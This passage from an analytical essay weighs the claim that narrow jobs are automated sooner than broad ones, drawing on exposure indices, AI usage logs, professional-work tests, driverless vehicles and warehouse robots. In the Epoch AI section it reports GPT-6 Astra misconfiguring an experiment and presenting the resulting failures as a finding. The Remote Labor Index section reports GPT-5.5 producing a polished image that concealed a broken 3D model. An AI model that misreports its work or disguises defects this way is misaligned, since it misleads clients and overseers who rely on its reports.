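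Part of the fall from 47 to 9 per cent comes from using a cut-off. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an average risk of 80 per cent. If every worker is assigned the average, all 100 are above the 70 per cent cut-off. If half have a risk of 95 per cent and half 65 per cent, the average is the same, but only 50 are above the cut-off.

Arntz and her co-authors show that tasks outside the core of an occupation matter. Forecasters often cite their result as evidence that variety protects jobs, but it mainly concerns differences between workers, and a bookkeeper who meets clients doesn't necessarily have more tasks than one who does not. The extra tasks lowered the estimated risk because they were hard for machines to do, so giving a clerk three more kinds of data entry would not lower the risk, even though it would broaden the job.

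### Rating tasks instead of occupations

The much-cited exposure rating from 2023, which asks whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, comes from *GPTs are GPTs* by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors. They sorted tasks into three main classes, using both human annotators and the language model GPT-4. The table gives the weight usually attached to each class and the share of tasks that GPT-4 put in it, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?*

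| Could a language model halve the time? | Weight | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 45% |
| Yes, by itself | 1 | 14% |
| Only with extra software or the ability to read images | ½ | 41% |

An occupation's exposure is the average of its tasks' weights. The weight of ½ for tasks that need software nobody has built yet is a convention, since no data can settle the right value, but the results depend on it heavily. The number of US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 is 5.5 million if that weight is 0, 36.2 million if it is ½, and 74.1 million if it is 1.

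The rating is also getting old. *Who Counts as Exposed?* repeats it with seven newer models, which must split each task into parts and base their answer on the part that takes most of the time. Most occupations keep roughly their old rank, but on the version adjusted to observed use, court reporters, who transcribe hearings as they happen, fall from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

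Averaging exposure across a job's tasks removes most of the information about the job's breadth. A job with one exposed task out of two averages 0.5, and so does a job with ten out of twenty. If a firm automates the exposed tasks, the first worker has one task left and the second has ten. Weighting the tasks by time would not help, because the exposed half of the working day could still consist of one task or ten.

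Some exposure indices deliberately remove the effect of a job's breadth. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) rates British jobs on 44 activities and weights each activity by how important workers said it was. It then divides by the total importance of the job's activities, since otherwise jobs with more essential tasks would automatically score higher. That is sensible for measuring exposure, but the resulting score can't show whether a broad job is safer than a narrow one.

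### How the ILO uses the spread of scores

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, assigns each occupation to an exposure category using both the average of its task scores and their spread, measured by the standard deviation. To produce these scores, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, surveyed 1,640 Polish workers about how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks, and asked experts to review a sample of the answers. A language model then used the corrected scores to rate the tasks in the international classification of occupations from 0 to 1.

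| Category | Average | Condition on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 (highest exposure) | 0.6 or more | average − spread is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 to 0.6 | average + spread is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | average + spread is at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 1 | below 0.4 | average + spread is at least 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | below 0.5 | average + spread is above 0.4 |
| Not exposed | all others | none |

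At the top of the scale, a wide spread keeps out occupations in which some tasks score much lower than the rest. Lower down, a wider spread can move an occupation into a higher category. An occupation with an average of 0.35 belongs to gradient 1 if its spread is 0.2, because some of its tasks are quite exposed, but to "minimal exposure" if its spread is 0.1.

In gradient 3 the spread makes no difference, since an average of 0.5 or more meets the condition by itself. The definitions also leave a gap. A job with two tasks scored 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 0.3. Its scores are too uneven for gradient 4, and its average is too high for gradient 3, so under a literal reading of the table it would count as not exposed. Presumably no real occupation has such scores, since the ILO would otherwise have noticed the gap.

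The spread is closer than the average to what matters for the rule. Schmidt and colleagues' historical data also suggest that uneven exposure protects employment. But the spread does not measure how many tasks a job has. A job with two tasks, scored 0.7 and 0.5, has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 0.1, which puts it in gradient 4. A job with twenty tasks, ten scored 0.7 and ten scored 0.5, has the same average and spread, so it is also in gradient 4. Gmyrek and colleagues also give every task equal weight, because the classification does not record how often workers do each one.

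About a quarter of the world's workers are in one of the four gradients, but gradient 4 includes only 13 occupations, with 3.3 per cent of workers. Most of the 13 are clerical. They include data-entry clerks and typists, whose jobs are narrow, and general office clerks, whose job is broad. Nearly all the tasks in these occupations involve processing text and records. Gmyrek and colleagues describe the bundle of tasks in most other occupations as a buffer against full automation, but an office clerk's tasks are so alike that they provide little buffer.

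### Robots, software and AI reach different workers

Exposure ratings for different technologies rank occupations in almost opposite orders. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (Özgul, Fregin and colleagues, 2024) compares exposure to robots, software and AI using records of about 3 million German workers from 2012 to 2019. It measures exposure by matching the wording of patents for each technology with descriptions of what people do at work.

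Exposure to robots falls steeply as wages rise, while exposure to software is highest in middle-wage jobs and exposure to AI is highest in the highest-wage jobs. More complex work is less exposed to robots and software but more exposed to AI. Manual jobs are the most exposed to robots, whether or not they are routine. Non-routine analytical work, such as planning and supervision, is even more exposed to AI than routine work is.

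The patents date from before chatbots, which probably explains why Özgul and colleagues find low AI exposure in business organisation, law and administration. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, by contrast, gives legal occupations an average exposure of 0.60, more than twice the average for all occupations. Studies of "AI exposure" can therefore agree that skilled workers are more exposed but disagree about which ones.

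The British index, which measures exposure to language models, has much the same gradient. Senior managers, professionals and technicians average 69 on its scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most exposed. Lower managers, associate professionals and clerical staff average 65; skilled trades, personal services and sales average 29; and machine operatives and elementary workers average 14. Reading and writing long documents are among the most exposed activities. All nine language models that Henseke and colleagues used as raters rated physical strength and stamina the least exposed.

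The nine models agree much less about how exposed jobs are in absolute terms. The share of British jobs they score above 0.5 ranges from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent. Headline percentages of jobs exposed to AI may therefore depend more on the model used than on the jobs, but the difference between professionals and warehouse workers does not depend on the model.

Bouquet and Sheffi combined the 2023 ratings with their estimates of how US workers divide their labour among tasks. For each class, the table shows the amount of work, its share of total pay, and the kind of work that makes up most of the class.

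| Exposure of the task | Share of employment | Share of pay | Largest part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 33.6% | manual (63.5%) |
| To a language model by itself | 15.0% | 15.1% | routine cognitive (67.4%) |
| Only through extra software | 42.0% | 51.2% | non-routine cognitive (70.3%) |

Pay per unit of work is about 22 per cent below average in the first row and 22 per cent above it in the last. These figures reflect which occupations the tasks belong to, because Bouquet and Sheffi divide each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to the work each involves. The table is also a reason to qualify the idea that AI has reversed the old pattern. The work a chatbot can speed up on its own is still mainly routine office work, as the older theory would predict, and the exposure of better-paid work depends largely on additional software.

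On these ratings, the management consultant is more exposed to language models than the warehouse packer, which is the reverse of the rule's order. For robots, the order matches the rule. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates driving and warehouse jobs as highly exposed to machines that already exist. It estimates that robots can do, mostly in limited settings, three quarters of physical tasks in the US, which take up 34 per cent of all working hours. Robots and language models together reach about 80 per cent of tasks, weighted by working time.

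These are again estimates of capability. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and if robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Physical work is also hard to automate for reasons other than cost.

### Does breadth matter once desk work and physical work are separated?

If narrow jobs are more often physical, simply comparing them with broad jobs will mostly compare physical work with desk work. Suppose every desk job has an exposure to language models of 0.6 and every physical job 0.1, whatever its breadth. If 80 per cent of narrow jobs are physical but only 30 per cent of broad ones are, average exposure is 0.20 for narrow jobs and 0.45 for broad jobs. Broad jobs look more than twice as exposed, even though breadth has no effect.

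Among desk jobs, the published ratings show little sign that breadth affects exposure much. The ILO puts data-entry clerks, whose work is narrow, in the same top exposure category as office clerks, whose work is broad. Research and development managers, whose work is varied, rank near the top of the British index, as do information technology and media professionals.

Breadth may matter more within physical work. Anthropic finds that nursing and general repair, unlike driving and warehouse jobs, are not very exposed to robots, because current machines can do little of the work even in tightly controlled settings. Nurses and general repairers have to handle many different objects and situations, while a warehouse worker may spend the day picking and packing. This fits the rule that narrower jobs are automated sooner, but only if one measures narrowness by concentration rather than by number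 of tasks, because truck drivers and nurses have equally long task lists.

Even so, the difference in exposure may have little to do with breadth. Lifting a patient safely would be hard for a robot even if it were a nurse's only task, and a repairer who only replaced pipes under old sinks would still work in a different cramped space each time. A better test would compare exposure with task concentration separately for desk and physical occupations, holding the difficulty of individual tasks constant.

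### How much of each job people already do with AI

Records of use show what people have tried to do with AI, regardless of what raters think is possible. Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET's tasks and counts how many of an occupation's tasks appear. In an early count, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 per cent of occupations, and for at least three quarters in about 4 per cent. Anthropic (2026) raised the first figure to 49 per cent in a January report. Data from February barely changed that figure, as Anthropic (2026) reported in March, because people were mostly using Claude for tasks already in the data. The figure is cumulative, so a task still counts if people stop using Claude for it.

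AI reaches part of many occupations and nearly all of very few. This gap between the two thresholds seems to support the rule, but the length of an occupation's task list by itself affects its chance of reaching the higher one. Suppose people use AI for any given task with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. An occupation with four tasks and one with twenty would each have a 76 per cent chance of reaching a quarter of its tasks. The chance of reaching three quarters would be 8 per cent with four tasks and about 0.004 per cent with twenty. Tasks in the same occupation tend to resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller, but occupations with short lists will still tend to be overrepresented among those that use AI for nearly everything and among those that use it for nothing.

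Counting tasks can also miss narrow jobs completely. Claude covers two of the nine tasks listed for data-entry workers, or 22 per cent, which is just below the 25 per cent threshold. But one of those two tasks, reading data from documents and entering it, takes up most of the working day.

To allow for this, Anthropic also calculates

effective coverage = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × Claude's success rate)

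Suppose a data-entry worker spends 80 per cent of the time entering data and 5 per cent on the only other task Claude covers, and Claude succeeds 70 per cent of the time at both. Effective coverage is then 0.85 × 0.7, or about 60 per cent. If Claude covers half of a microbiologist's tasks but these take only a fifth of the day, effective coverage is 14 per cent at the same success rate. These numbers are invented, but the order matches what Anthropic found. Data-entry workers have some of the highest effective coverage of any occupation, while microbiologists score lower than the share of their tasks Claude covers would suggest, because they spend so much time on hands-on laboratory work.

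So the narrow job ranks low by the number of tasks covered and high by the time covered. The second ranking is the better guide to how much work AI could take over, and it gives the rule some support among desk jobs. It doesn't show that narrow desk jobs are generally more exposed, because a narrow job's coverage depends on one or two tasks and will be unusually low if AI can't do them. The success rates may also be too high, because Claude assessed its own conversations.

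In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and other Microsoft researchers made a similar measure from about 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Bing Copilot. They scored occupations by how often people sought help with the activities involved, how often the chatbot succeeded and how much of each activity it could cover. Interpreters and translators came first, with writers and sales representatives also near the top. Nursing assistants and dredge operators were near the bottom. Both ends include fairly narrow and fairly broad jobs, and the clearest difference between the ends is again whether the work consists of handling information or things.

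### Do the ratings predict use?

Across occupations, the 2023 rating has a correlation of 0.64 with "observed exposure", Anthropic's measure of use. The two agree partly because Anthropic's measure combines usage data with ratings of what AI could do in theory. *Who Counts as Exposed?* explains that a task counts only if its 2023 rating is at least 0.5 and the sample contains at least 100 work-related uses. A task with a lower rating is recorded as zero, however often people use Claude for it.

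The rating is much worse at predicting use among tasks that pass this filter, meaning those rated at least 0.5. Given one such task for which the measure records use and another for which it does not, the rating puts the used one higher only 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The rating is therefore useful for separating desk work from physical work, but of very little use for predicting which kinds of desk work people will hand to AI first.

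Henseke and colleagues had a more independent check on the index, a survey in which British workers reported whether they used AI. Given one worker who does and one who does not, the index ranks the AI user as more exposed 72 per cent of the time. But a worker who uses AI only to write one email a week could also have answered "yes".

### What chat logs miss

Usage data link conversations to occupations by the task requested and don't show whether the user works in that occupation. In Anthropic's data for May 2026, counter and rental clerks rank third among all occupations by use. The tasks recorded for them include recommending products and advising on how to care for them, so most of these conversations probably come from shoppers. Radiologists score high on effective coverage because Claude does well at interpreting diagnostic images, but some of those images may come from patients who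 want to understand their own scans.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, and the share of their work they thought AI could do was systematically higher than the observed exposure measured from usage logs. One likely reason is that nobody does every task on an occupation's list. If AI can do four of the twenty tasks on a list, and a worker does eight tasks including those four, the worker will answer "half", while the share of the whole list is 20 per cent. The respondents also use AI more than most people, which may raise their estimates.

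The largest gap in data on Claude use is work done without a general chatbot. Lawyers may use specialised legal services, and Claude's logs do not record the use of a hospital's image-reading system. Even within Anthropic's data, conversations with Claude differ from the traffic of companies that build Claude into their software. In November 2025, office and administrative tasks made up 15 per cent of the company traffic and 8 per cent of the conversations. About three quarters of the company traffic was automation, meaning that the user handed over a task with little further involvement, compared with less than half of the conversations.

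This gap could hide the cases the rule is about. A firm with hundreds of people entering invoices has good reason to buy a dedicated system, and once it is running, nobody needs a chatbot for that work. Someone with twenty varied tasks is more likely to ask a chatbot for help with each. Chat logs would then show much more use in the broad job than in the narrow one, even if machines had taken over far more of the narrow job.

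## Broad desk work and narrow physical work: tests and deployments

The main counterexample to the rule is that management consultants are more exposed to language models than warehouse packers. So far, the evidence for this has been ratings, which are only judgements about what AI could do. Machines already in use and tests on real work are better evidence.

### Why one model can do many kinds of desk work

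Most desk work consists of reading and producing text, figures, images and computer code. People have put vast amounts of all four online, so a model trained on this material learns to write contracts, lesson plans and software at the same time. Its developer does not have to collect separate data for each occupation.

Nearly all desk tasks also share an interface of screen, keyboard and mouse, so a model that can operate these can use software written for people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises calendars, analyses scientific data and builds websites. The model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

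Giving such a model another kind of task takes little effort, because the user only has to type a different instruction. The price of the best models can still matter. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. But whether a model is worth its price depends on the value of the task and whether a cheaper model can do it, not on how many other tasks the worker has.

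In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This is an extremely broad ability, but Mollick adds that using a computer is just one task among many in most actual jobs. A model could therefore master every desk task in a broad job while the worker still has to attend meetings, visit sites and deal with difficult colleagues.

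### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the other half of the counterexample in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

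Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applies the paradox to about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET. Nearly everyone should be about equally good at a skill that evolved long ago, but people should differ widely in a recent skill such as mathematics. Schaal therefore treats wide variation in human performance as a sign that a task will be easy for AI. The index also accounts for how much digital data exists for the task, how much the task depends on knowledge that people cannot put into words, and how far the brain has an efficient design for it that artificial networks lack. It ranks management and science as the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least.

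The index correlates at 0.72 with the 2023 ratings of what language models can speed up. This supports the theory less than it appears to, because both use language models to judge the same list of tasks. The divide between desk work and physical work is at least very consistent across such ratings. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, find that the white-collar share of employment explains 91 per cent of the variation in average exposure among 141 countries, although they calculate that exposure from each country's mix of occupations.

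Moravec's paradox is about which tasks are hard for machines, not how many tasks a job includes. It can explain why a broad desk job is more exposed to automation than a narrow physical one, but it doesn't show whether breadth matters within either kind of work.

### What one line in a task list can hide

Developers have no equivalent of the internet's text for training robots. A video of someone packing a box shows where the hands go but not how hard they press, and a robot whose gripper differs from a human hand has to move differently. Developers can record people steering robots by remote control, but that produces only an hour of data for each hour of work.

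Companies also have to buy hardware for every place where the work happens. A software company can serve another thousand clerks by renting more computing power, but automating another thousand packing benches takes something like another thousand robots, each with motors that wear out. This is a large part of why robots can do many tasks but are cheaper than people for only a few of them.

Mistakes are often harder to undo in physical work. A model that gets one paragraph in ten wrong may still save a lawyer time, because the lawyer can delete the bad paragraphs from a draft, but the same error rate on bends would be unacceptable in a self-driving truck.

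Situational variety makes all three problems worse. O\*NET's list may describe a driver's main task in one line, but the task includes driving at night, in fog, past an overturned lorry and through a junction where a police officer is overruling the traffic lights. Each situation is rare, so developers have little data on it, and a mistake in any of them can kill someone.

Rare situations matter more when the machine cannot stop and wait for help. Suppose a robot picks 600 items an hour and fails at one in a hundred, and a person needs 30 seconds to sort out each failure. The robot needs three minutes of help an hour, so one person could look after up to 20 robots. Suppose also that a truck meets one situation an hour that it cannot handle, and a person needs three minutes to deal with it. Both jobs are narrow, and the machines are equally capable in the sense that they need the same amount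 of help on average. But if the truck is travelling at motorway speed and cannot stop safely, someone has to be ready to take over within seconds. In practice that requires one person per truck, which saves no labour.

### Isolated desk tasks and whole projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, which covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The test has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220. Experts in each occupation wrote the tasks, and experts compare a model's work with a person's and explain which they prefer and why. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, they rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than a person's in nearly half of the tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since. Each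 task is self-contained and the model gets one attempt, so the test doesn't require it to clarify what a client meant or revise its work after a complaint.

Because GDPval's tasks come from named occupations, researchers could test the rule by comparing a model's success rate in each occupation with the occupation's task concentration, adjusting for task difficulty. The test would detect only a strong effect. With 44 occupations, a correlation has to be about 0.30 to be distinguishable from zero. Each occupation also has only about 30 tasks, so a success rate of 50 per cent would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. Even a clear result would show only whether AI does better at single tasks from narrow jobs, not whether it can do an entire job.

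The Remote Labor Index comes closer to whole jobs. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. An AI agent gets the client's original brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out, in the same year as GDPval, the best agent succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, which may well do better.

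In 2025, the best models matched experts on nearly half of isolated tasks but on hardly any whole projects. Some of this gap probably reflects the type of work, because the index includes a lot of 3D modelling, video and audio. But a project also has many requirements, and a client can reject it for missing just one. If a model has an independent 83 per cent chance of meeting each of ten requirements, it meets all ten only 16 per cent of the time, about Fable 5's score.

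That explanation doesn't fit the Center for AI Safety's finding that success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken the freelancer. If the explanation were right, longer projects should be much harder, and the model would succeed just 2 per cent of the time on projects with twenty requirements. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game.

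This is evidence against a simple version of the rule, in which AI fails at broad work because there is more of it. Failures seem to depend more on whether the project contains something the model cannot do at all. The evidence is not very strong, because Fable 5 succeeded in only 38 projects, so there can't be many at each length. A long project is also not necessarily varied. An illustrator may spend forty hours on a single drawing, while an assistant may do five different things in an hour.

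The results also show that narrow desk tasks can be hard for AI. Transcribing music all day is about as narrow as a desk job gets, yet AI still could not do it in July. By contrast, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. Players of that game take turns, so a model can spend any amount of time on a move, whereas in a real-time game it has to react to events as they happen, as a driver does.

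Someone also has to check the work. In one project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was a misshapen, untextured block. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent judge the projects instead of people, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the correct figure. A firm that gives whole projects to AI therefore still needs people who can open the files and recognise bad work. Checking may take much less time than doing the project, but it is hard to automate with the same kind of AI.

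### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

A third test uses tasks from one employer, Epoch AI. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one of its researchers had AI agents try real tasks from their own job, and the agents failed at all of them. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the standard for employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but all of their work would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it.

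In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models, with Fable 5.2 averaging 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would have. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

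The finding that no model could do any of the tasks is partly a result of how Epoch AI chose them. It had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always make AI look incapable, however much of the job AI has taken over.

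The chart task also shows how AI enters a broad job. It has a clear result that an employee can check at a glance before carrying on with the report. The remaining tasks need more judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models. A researcher who had designed the experiment would probably have noticed the mistake. Garicano and colleagues call a job a strong bundle when its tasks are linked in this way.

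These results fit the rule better as a claim about displacement than as a claim about capability. Models can do a large part of almost every task in a broad research job, far more than machines can do of many narrow physical jobs. They cannot yet replace the researcher, because employers want the last 18 per cent of the requirements met as well. The number of tasks is not the obstacle, since the same model attempted all of them and came close on several of the requirements of each. A narrow job that consisted only of planning experiments would be just as safe for now.

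### Driverless cars and trucks

Driving is the most important test of the rule in physical work, because a driver's job is narrow by task concentration but the situations vary enormously. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, shows that machines can now drive very well. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million miles up to June, they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

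Even so, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but kept driving on city streets.

Freeways are in many ways easier to drive on than city streets because they have no pedestrians or junctions and everyone is going in the same direction. The cars failed in a situation that is rare and looks different each time. Human drivers also misjudge closures, but one driver's mistake doesn't stop the others from working. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in a few is a reason to take all of them off the freeway. A firm that had dismissed its drivers would have had to find new ones that week. Businesses that depend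 on deliveries may therefore keep some drivers even when self-driving vehicles are safer on average.

Driverless trucks have driven far fewer miles. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer, because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. The truck still drove itself, but Aurora had to pay someone to sit in the cab. By October 2025 its trucks had driven about 100,000 miles with and without an observer, roughly what one long-haul trucker drives in a year. That figure is more than a year old, and the total must have grown since. Kodiak started somewhere easier, with trucks that carry sand on private roads in the West Texas oilfields.

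Aurora and Kodiak both picked routes where conditions vary little. Aurora's first route mostly follows one interstate in a state with little snow, and Kodiak's trucks met hardly any public traffic. Choosing such routes narrows the task without changing its name. Success on them is therefore only partial evidence about the rest of the network, where human drivers still do nearly all the work.

A truck that can drive only on freeways could still displace many drivers if firms can separate that part of the trip. Suppose a run takes ten hours, eight of them on the freeway. A person hauls the trailer to a depot near the freeway, a self-driving truck takes it to a depot at the other end, and another person hauls it the last few miles. If the two swaps take half an hour of human time in total, moving the same freight takes 2.5 hours of human work instead of ten. This leaves out coupling trailers,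 inspecting trucks and changing tyres, which people still have to do. The firm saves driver hours because most of the job is one long task, as the rule suggests, and because that task is easy to separate at a depot.

### Warehouses and general-purpose robots

In warehouses, machines took over carrying before picking. A robot can bring a shelf to a worker along a marked floor, and every trip is much the same. Taking one item out of a crowded bin is harder, because the items differ in shape, weight and softness and lie in a different position each time. In May 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, and said it could handle about three quarters of the types of item in the company's warehouses. When Vulcan can't move an item, it signals for a person to help.

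A picker may have only one task, but Vulcan can do it for only three quarters of the warehouse's stock, so the warehouse still needs pickers for the rest. If all types of item sold equally well and robots did all the picking they could, the firm would still need a quarter as many pickers. The argument that a machine eliminates a one-task job by doing its task holds only if the machine can do the task in every situation, and the wide variety of situations in picking prevents that.

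A warehouse owner can also reduce the variety. Imas and Shukla mention "dark warehouses" abroad that run around the clock with very few people. Their owners designed them for machines from the start, so the owners can choose standard boxes and do without the aisles, lighting and shelf heights that people need. Prony did much the same for calculation. Redesigning an old building this way is expensive, which may be why old and new warehouses look so different.

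General-purpose robots should eventually make this kind of redesign unnecessary, but progress in physical work has so far been slow. Anthropic estimates that each year, robots have become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously could not do. At that rate, halving what is left would take 34 years. AI has progressed much faster on freelance desk work. In less than a year, the share of projects in the Remote Labor Index that the best agent could not do fell from 97.5 to 84.2 per cent, a relative reduction of 14 per cent.

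The two figures are not directly comparable. A project counts in the index only if the work is good enough to sell, while Anthropic counts many tasks that robots can do only in limited settings. The contrast is starker as a result, because robots are improving more slowly even by the more lenient standard. But the robot figure is an average over a long period in which engineers programmed most robots for one task at a time. Robots controlled by one model that learns several tasks, as language models do, could improve much faster. If they do, the rule will also weaken in physical work, since a firm could use the same machine for a packer's few tasks and for the wider range of tasks a repairer does.

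### Has narrowness brought automation forward in trucking and warehousing?

Imas and Shukla set no date for their warning about truck drivers and warehouse workers, so nothing that has happened by late 2026 could refute it. But the evidence can show whether narrowness has attracted investment or led to faster replacement of workers.

Companies have invested in driverless trucks and warehouse robots before anyone could be sure they would work, which fits the argument. However, Imas and Shukla put the number of Americans who drive trucks at roughly 3 million, so the total hours spent driving explain the investment at least as well as the narrowness of the job. Separating the two explanations would require looking at narrow jobs that few people do, or at tasks that take up a little time in many jobs. Language models help with such tasks. Their developers have spent enormous sums on a product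 that helps in broad desk jobs but usually does not save a whole salary.

There is less evidence that AI is replacing workers faster in the broad job. Consultants have AI for much of their work but have kept their jobs. Driverless trucks run on only a few routes, most truckers drive as they did before, and most warehouses still depend on people for picking and packing. AI is more capable and more widely used in consulting than in trucking, but it hasn't clearly displaced workers in either job first. Truckers could still be replaced sooner once driverless trucks can handle a whole trip.

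Situational variety, unlike narrowness alone, gives a reason to expect drivers and warehouse workers to lose their jobs at different times. A retailer can build a warehouse where robots rarely encounter anything new, and a stuck robot can wait for a person. A haulage firm has to use the roads as they are, at speeds that leave no time to wait. Of the two occupations that Imas and Shukla single out, machines therefore seem likely to take over warehouse work first, at least in new buildings.

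## What has happened to employment in narrow and broad jobs

AI has not yet clearly displaced truckers or consultants, but employment records cover hundreds of other occupations. Most studies of these records, like the exposure ratings, leave out how many tasks a job combines. The evidence closest to a direct test of the rule comes from occupations and freelance projects that consist of little more than one task.

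### Companies that built their own AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tracked employment inside US public companies as they adopted AI, using about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job adverts. Some profiles belong to people who develop AI for their employer, and a language model extracted the purpose of each system from their job descriptions. One JPMorgan employee, for example, worked on forecasting fraud in car, card and home loans.

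This produced more than a million uses of AI. Hampole and colleagues matched them to O\*NET's tasks by comparing the wording, much as Schmidt and colleagues did with patents. For each occupation at each company, they then calculated the average exposure of its tasks and the spread, giving both more weight at companies with more uses of AI. Their preferred estimate for the occupation's share of the company's workforce over the next five years is

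change in share = −14.5% × average exposure + 7.5% × spread of exposure

where both are in standard deviations from the mean. The spread helps because workers can move their time to the tasks that AI does not do. The two measures usually rise together, with a correlation of about 0.67. An occupation whose average exposure is one standard deviation above the mean will typically have a spread two thirds of a standard deviation above it, so its share falls by about 9.5 per cent instead of 14.5.

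As with patents, a simple comparison could mislead if companies build AI for the jobs they find hard to fill. Hampole and colleagues therefore looked for differences in AI adoption that were unrelated to a company's later needs, and found them in the universities each company had hired from between 2005 and 2009. The banks BNY Mellon and State Street do similar business, but BNY Mellon hired mostly from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while State Street hired mostly from those in Massachusetts and the rest of New England. If one bank's usual universities later produced more AI specialists, that bank could adopt AI more cheaply. The estimates combine these differences with how exposed each occupation was at other companies.

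Hampole and colleagues adopted that method when they revised the paper in September 2025. In February, they had used hiring between companies. If United Health often recruited from Target, and Target took on AI developers, United Health would probably end up with some of them. The two effects were −14 and +8 per cent in the first version, so the new method hardly changed the result.

But the effect of spread depends heavily on using such a method. Without it, one standard deviation of extra spread raises an occupation's employment by only 1.3 to 1.9 per cent, while average exposure lowers it by 5.7 to 8.7 per cent. Hampole and colleagues think errors in measuring exposure weaken both effects in the simpler comparison, and that the errors are probably worse for spread. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for spread is less secure than the evidence for average exposure.

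The overall losses were small because companies that adopted AI also grew faster. Relative to the average occupation, employment over five years fell by 2.2 per cent in business and financial occupations and by 4.6 per cent in food preparation and serving. AI could do few of the tasks in food preparation and serving, but employment fell because these employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly than those that did. Many kitchen jobs are narrow, but no machine took over the work, so this loss isn't displacement.

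### Uneven exposure is not the same as a broad job

The revised paper calls the spread the "concentration" of exposure, meaning how unevenly AI affects a job's tasks. This is easy to confuse with task concentration, which measures how the worker's time is divided among those tasks.

In one of the paper's examples, the two ideas look closely related. Telemarketers and sales managers have about the same average exposure to AI that automates customer service, but the exposure is concentrated in fewer of the sales managers' tasks, so the model predicts smaller losses for them. Sales managers also have the broader job, so this prediction fits the rule.

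A narrow job can also be safer than a broad one by this measure, which counts higher variance in task exposure as safer. A job with two tasks, whose exposures are 0.9 and 0.1, has the same average exposure as a job with twenty tasks that all have an exposure of 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 in the narrow job and 0 in the broad one.

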